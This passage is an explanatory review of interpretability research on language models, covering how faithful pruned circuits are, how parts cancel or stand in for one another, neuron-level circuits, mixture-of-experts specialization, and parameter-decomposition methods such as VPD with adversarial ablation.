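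The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning from 100 random starting points, and 77 of the runs met the loss target. Many of the resulting circuits almost always predicted the wrong pronoun on same-gender prompts.

The drop from 89% to 81% is consistent with the second name having a small influence in the full model. If so, pruning may have kept a minor part of the computation and made the circuit rely on it entirely. The circuit would still be misleading, because it would give the wrong prediction for most same-gender prompts.

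Different circuits for the same task can behave similarly. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They used common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different edges, even across repeated runs with equally common tokens, but they worked about equally well on all the tokens. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

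These results are compatible because the copying circuits were tested on new tokens but the same rule, while Drori's same-gender prompts separated two rules that had given identical answers during pruning. If several sets of edges can each do a task, the full model may use more edges than any one circuit contains. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a single circuit doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism.

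### How LayerNorm helps a pruned model

LayerNorm's rescaling, which Zhang's clamp limits, can make up for many missing nodes. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 to the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10, and everything else in the residual stream has length 30 at right angles to it. The whole vector has length √(10² + 30²) ≈ 31.6. Dividing by that length leaves 10 / 31.6 ≈ 0.32 in the direction that favours the right answer.

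If pruning keeps only one of the 20 nodes and reduces everything else to length 1, the vector's length falls to about 1.12, and the part that favours the right answer becomes 0.5 / 1.12 = 0.45. One node then has a stronger effect than all 20 had together before pruning. If LayerNorm still divided by 31.6, the result would be only 0.016.

Drori found that the residual stream did shrink in the pruned models. Making LayerNorm divide by the same amounts as in the full model led to much larger circuits at the same loss, but it didn't reliably make them more faithful. On the same-gender prompts, circuits from the larger of two models became more faithful, while those from the smaller one became less faithful.

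Drori stresses that these results count against the pruning method, not against weight-sparse training itself. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

The results also don't apply directly to every circuit Gao and colleagues found. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes instead of 10. Gao and colleagues also used their bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict mistakes that the full model makes on long lists, a kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed.

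### Parts that cancel

Removing many parts at once can hide their effects. Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by d = 3. The circuit contributes 3 to d, and outside the circuit, part P adds 5 and part Q subtracts 5. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

| P | Q | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 3 | 0.05 |
| Removed | Removed | 3 | 0.05 |
| Removed | Kept | −2 | 2.13 |
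| Kept | Removed | 8 | 0.0003 |

Removing P and Q together doesn't change the output, so both look unnecessary, but removing P alone makes the model choose the wrong answer. The usual scores don't reveal the problem. The circuit alone gives 3, like the full model, so its faithfulness is 1. Ablating the circuit leaves only P and Q, which sum to 5 − 5 = 0, so its completeness is also perfect.

Researchers have only checked the task's prompts, so P and Q may not cancel on other prompts and could matter there. Pruning also searches for sets of nodes whose removal keeps the loss low. Even 20 nodes can be kept or removed in about a million combinations, so the search has many chances to find removals whose errors happen to cancel.

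A stricter test removes different subsets of the parts outside the circuit. If each of the four combinations is equally likely, the average loss in the example is 0.56 instead of 0.05. The average logit difference is still 3, so the test has to use the loss or look at each subset separately. A commenter on Drori's post recommends random subsets, or subsets chosen to do the most damage, and adds that this makes freezing LayerNorm unnecessary. A circuit that depends on the residual stream being small will fail when many of the other nodes are restored.

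The cancellation example also shows how a circuit can outperform its model. Keeping P but removing Q gives a logit difference of 8, compared with the model's 3, for a faithfulness of 2.67. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) note in *Slaying the Hydra* that one common summary of faithfulness rewards such results, although another penalises them. If the aim is to explain the model, this circuit has left out something important.

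### Parts that replace each other

In other cases, a part looks unimportant because another takes over when it is removed. GPT-2's circuit for IOI has main heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that do more when the main heads are removed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored each group by how much performance fell without it, the main heads scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74. They then averaged over many sets of heads and held some later heads at their normal values so that those heads couldn't compensate. This raised the main heads' score to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

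Researchers can look for missing backups by removing parts of the circuit. They remove each subset of the circuit in turn from both the circuit and the full model, and check whether the two still perform alike. If the circuit contains a main head but not its backup, removing the main head will hurt the circuit more than the model. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) applies this test to a circuit for addition problems whose answers are all one too high. After the same removals, the scores of the circuit and the full model rose and fell together but usually differed slightly, so the paper calls the circuit only partially complete.

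This test would miss P and Q because they stay in the full model and keep cancelling each other, no matter what one removes from the circuit. Finding both kinds of error requires removing different parts of the model, both inside and outside the circuit.

### Small circuits in a model with dense weights

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits that perform four subject-verb agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with dense weights and no special training for sparsity. For example, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", or "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". For each task, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts and kept those with the highest scores. They then tested this circuit on 40 other pairs, replacing the remaining nodes with their average activations.

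They compared circuits built from a feed-forward layer's neuron activations, taken just after the nonlinear function, with circuits built from the layer's output, which is what it adds to the residual stream. The circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller. The factor was also about 100 in Gemma 2 2B.

The model, tasks and ablation method were the same, so the difference comes from the basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron writes to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, so preserving one neuron's effect takes one node when the nodes are neurons but can take thousands when the nodes are those entries. Individual neurons are also special because one can't rotate a hidden layer as freely as the residual stream.

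The first experiments used Sundararajan and colleagues' method of averaging derivatives along a path. Arora and colleagues then tried RelP, which holds attention patterns, normalisation and part of each nonlinear function fixed when computing derivatives. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as circuits made from SAE latents. The model has roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons, and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes in the total of 200.

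A small circuit is therefore not evidence of sparse weights. A large circuit doesn't show that a model's computation is spread out either, because the researchers may have chosen an unhelpful basis. The choice of basis also affects comparisons between sparse and dense models. Gao and colleagues count residual entries as nodes in both, but only sparse training encourages the model to give individual entries a clear role. Some of the 16-fold difference in circuit size could come from that choice of nodes.

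The 200 neurons don't do everything the model needs to produce a verb. The averages come from the task's own prompts, so the ablated neurons still supply whatever those prompts have in common. The logit difference also measures only the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Since Arora and colleagues ablate all the other neurons together, their scores don't rule out cancellation. The commenter on Drori's post suspects cancellation may affect recent work on neurons, but hasn't checked. It may be less of a problem here than in Drori's experiments, because Arora and colleagues rank neurons one by one instead of searching for the set that gives the lowest loss.

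Changing the neurons directly provides some independent evidence. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the chat version of the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores on this prompt and sorted 23 that had clear descriptions into six groups. Changing the strength of five of the groups altered the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

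Even a small number of neurons can have many connections. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for the agreement tasks and removed the weakest edges between them. They had to keep about 100,000 edges, or about 100 per starting neuron, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. Each edge is the effect of one neuron on another, not a single weight, so this count isn't directly comparable with the 9 edges in the string-closing circuit. But 100,000 edges are far too many for a person to read, and Arora and colleagues say that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too numerous to interpret easily.

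## Does a network use only a few of its parameters on each input?

A mixture-of-experts model is designed to use only a fraction of its weights on each token. An ordinary dense model multiplies by every weight on every token, but many of them may not affect the result. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small dense language model into about 10,000 pieces and found that roughly 205 of them are enough to approximate its output on an average token.

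### Different text, same experts?

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores every expert for the current token, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. The output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

where gᵢ is a routing weight computed from the scores and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128. Training usually includes a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts, because otherwise a few experts can end up doing all the work.

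Even so, different kinds of text may use mostly the same experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted exam questions into nine domains, such as mathematics and law, and listed the experts with the highest average routing weight in each. In OLMoE, an open model that runs 8 of 64 experts, the lists of eight for two domains had about 7.5 experts in common on average, compared with one for two random lists. The overlap was similar in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which also has two shared experts that run on every token.

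Part of this overlap may come from the method, because Wang and colleagues normally recorded routing only on the last token of each question. If the questions end with the same formatting, their last tokens will look alike whatever the subject. Averaging over a domain also hides experts that matter on only a few questions.

### Are experts easier to interpret?

An expert handles only the tokens routed to it, so it may need less superposition than a dense layer. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense model kept all 20 dimensions together, while the mixture-of-experts models divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other. The dense model stored more features than it had dimensions,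 whereas the mixture-of-experts models tended to store only about one feature per dimension. With few experts, this came with a higher reconstruction error.

Chaudhari and colleagues also report that superposition fell as the number of experts rose, but this trend is harder to interpret because the number of experts running at once also rose, from 1 to 5, and their measure divides by that number. The paper describes the weights in this measure in two ways. The division is correct if each expert is weighted by how often it runs, but it makes superposition look too low if the weights are average routing weights.

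Language models show a similar difference. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in 12 mixture-of-experts and dense models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a kind of LaTeX code, they trained a simple classifier on the activation of one neuron, then on the activations of up to 64 neurons. One neuron often did nearly as well as many in mixture-of-experts models, but much worse in dense models. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also did better on this test than a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. The advantage over dense models was smaller in Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

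The comparison may favour experts, though. Herbst and colleagues looked for the best result across every expert in every layer, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more chances to do well. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. If 90% of those tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 0.95. (F1 combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true examples found, and 1 is perfect.)

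Herbst and colleagues then had a language model label whole experts, using the 20 passages in which each expert most affected the residual stream. For instance, one expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX. To test the labels, a language model used them to distinguish passages where the expert was highly active from passages where other experts were, and most labels scored above 0.8. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks but don't claim that experts are free of superposition.

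Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that one label is not enough to describe an expert. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE latents that best predict when the router chooses it, then sorted the latents' descriptions into about 50 topics. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, the latents for an average expert covered 11.3 topics, compared with 16.6 for 20 latents chosen at random. One expert might respond to herbs and spices as well as C preprocessor directives. Some of an expert's topics may be related, since a broad field such as medicine could span several of them, but together they still cover much more than a single narrow task.

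Lasy and colleagues also tried Herbst and colleagues' labelling method on OLMoE with a harder test, in which the expert was active in only 15% of the passages. The labels scored 0.31, compared with 0.60 for descriptions that combine 45 latents. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the test in which half the passages were positive, because always answering yes scores 0.67 on that test but only 0.26 on this one. A label may also describe the passages where an expert has its largest effects but not most of the tokens the expert processes.

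Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics share an expert, as rare features share dimensions, because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. An expert could then represent each of its topics cleanly even though the router sends it a mixture. That would be consistent with the toy models, where Chaudhari and colleagues measured superposition in the experts' weights and not in the router's choices.

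### Splitting up a dense network

A dense network isn't already divided into blocks, so parameter decomposition has to search for components that add up to its weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in early 2025. APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter on each input. Each component is as large as the whole network, so storing many of them takes a lot of memory. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which uses much smaller pieces and tests whether a piece matters by ablating pieces at random. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models.

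Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 method, keeps SPD's small pieces but also searches for the ablations that do the most damage. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, and a remainder Δ:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent computes one number from its input, v_c · x, and multiplies a fixed vector, u_c, by that number. For example, if v is (1, 1) and u is (3, −1), the subcomponent adds its two inputs and multiplies the sum by 3 for the first output and by −1 for the second. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

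A second neural network takes the model's activations as input and predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent on each token. An importance of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent would not change the model's output, and an importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay.

To test these predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m between its predicted importance g and 1. If three subcomponents have importances of 1, 0.3 and 0, the first mask must be 1, the second can be anything from 0.3 to 1, and the third anything from 0 to 1. The remainder Δ always counts as unimportant. The masked model should give nearly the same outputs as the original for every permitted set of masks.

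Nobody can test every combination, so VPD chooses some masks at random and others adversarially, adjusting them step by step to change the output as much as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversarial search use the same settings on many tokens during training, because otherwise it could combine tiny amounts of noise from thousands of unused subcomponents and make almost any decomposition fail.

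Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in the output under adversarial masks;
- the change in the output under random masks;
- the total importance, which is the average over tokens of Σgᵖ for a positive number p;
- a frequency penalty for subcomponents that are important on many tokens;
- the size of Δ.

The first two terms use KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

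The frequency penalty is needed because two unrelated mechanisms can merge into one subcomponent. Suppose one reads x₁, the other reads x₂, and both write in the same direction. Their sum is still rank one, so a single subcomponent can hold both. If each is important on a different set of 100 tokens, the total importance is 200 whether they merge or not. The frequency penalty for a subcomponent with total importance N is proportional to N log₂(1 + N), which comes to about 1,332 for the two separately and 1,530 for the merged one, so it favours keeping them apart.

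### 205 subcomponents per token

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer trained on general text. It has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On an average token, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero, or 2.1% of those in use. The average per layer ranged from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last.

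Some subcomponents, the counterparts of dense SAE latents, are important on nearly every token. For example, two subcomponents in the second layer's attention make tokens attend to the ones just before them, and are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

The 205 subcomponents reproduce the model only approximately. The last column of the table shows how much of the original model's training compute it took to reach the same loss.

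| What remains in the model | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| All subcomponents with random masks, without Δ | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When the model uses only the subcomponents that VPD marks as important, it predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a result from GPT-4, where replacing a single layer with a 16-million-latent SAE reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. They caution that such percentages may not be comparable between models.

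### Adversarial ablation

Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can do far more damage. The table shows how the model's predictions changed as Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversarial search more steps to find such combinations.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
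| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect better adversarial searches to help. They don't think it should withstand every possible attack, since a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts the model isn't using. They suggest it should be robust to the ablations people would realistically perform, but admit they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

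A set of subcomponents that seems sufficient for a prediction can fail the adversarial test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction when everything else is removed. They found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. One group carries information about the princess's gender forward, and the other promotes pronouns in response to "lost". But under adversarial masks, the probability fell below 0.0005.

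When Bushnaq and colleagues included adversarial masks in the search, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress rival predictions. The researchers think the same problem affects much of the work that finds circuits with learned masks, because those methods don't test other combinations of ablations.

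### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four feed-forward layers with them. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This held whether the researchers counted active units per matrix, per layer or by the total number of parameters in those units.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours VPD, because they trained it to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders had to reproduce the output of each layer. When they trained and evaluated the methods on a range of matching objectives, VPD no longer did better in every respect, though it transferred better to objectives it hadn't been trained on.

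Larger transcoders often replace one general latent with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD does something similar by varying the number of subcomponents available to it from half to four times the number in the main experiment. VPD used about the same number each time, while the transcoders used more latents when they had 32,000 available instead of 4,000.

Adversarial masks keep VPD from splitting mechanisms in this way. Suppose it replaced one mechanism with three specialised copies, each able to do the whole job in its own context, and marked only one as important at a time. The masks could then leave the other two switched on, making the output three times as large as it should be.

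Bushnaq and colleagues compared how easy the pieces are to interpret by asking a language model to spot the one passage in a set where a given piece was inactive. VPD did about as well as the ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Editing emoticons

If a subcomponent has a specific job, changing it should have a specific effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these subcomponents with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

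For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers had used the subcomponent to find the training examples, so the adapters also benefited from the decomposition.

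The edit is good evidence that this subcomponent affects emoticons and not much else. But Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task that seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to it. The example therefore doesn't show how often such edits would work.

### Few components, possibly many connections

The figure of 205 depends partly on the training objective, which penalizes importance. A stronger penalty could lower the figure but raise the loss. But the penalty can't make every network look sparse. If a matrix passes on 100 independent signals and the output depends on all of them for every token, a decomposition that marks most pieces as unimportant should fail the ablation tests. Applying VPD to a network with random weights, as Farnik and colleagues did with Jacobian SAEs, would help show how much of the sparsity comes from what the network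 has learned.

Using few subcomponents is also different from using few individual weights. For example, the subcomponent with v = (1, 1) and u = (3, −1) is the matrix with rows (3, 3) and (−1, −1), which has no zeros. In this model, a feed-forward subcomponent takes at most 3,840 numbers to write down, but it can contribute to all 2.4 million entries of its matrix. Writing down 205 subcomponents therefore takes fewer than 800,000 numbers, or less than 3% of the weights they came from, even though they can affect every weight in the network. In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, most query and key subcomponents were also spread across several heads.

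None of the five training terms counts connections between subcomponents. With 205 subcomponents important on a token, about 21,000 pairs might interact, and there are almost 50 million pairs among all the subcomponents in use. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that components from APD and VPD also have virtual weights between them through the residual stream, and predicts that these include similar kinds of interference weights.

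Bushnaq and colleagues argue that unrelated subcomponents should interact little. If one feed-forward layer stores both the location of the Eiffel Tower and a method for adding months, training should discourage interactions that would make either answer wrong. They also suspect that removing so many subcomponents safely would be hard if most of them interacted.

In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate how much subcomponents interact by scoring pairs that write to the same feed-forward neurons. The score is high if two subcomponents have large weights to the same neurons and are often important and strongly active on the same tokens. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1, which is a subcomponent's score with itself. Many of the high scores were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The second layer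 had many more interactions, which may mean that the decomposition worked poorly there. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude, partly because it doesn't show whether an interaction affects the model's output.

The graphs Bushnaq and colleagues draw for single prompts, such as the one about the princess, don't settle the question either. They estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another on that prompt, but not how the influence would change with other inputs. One can't compute the model's output from such a graph alone, so Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete. They also regard using few parameters as only a stand-in for their ultimate goal, a short description of the computation itself.
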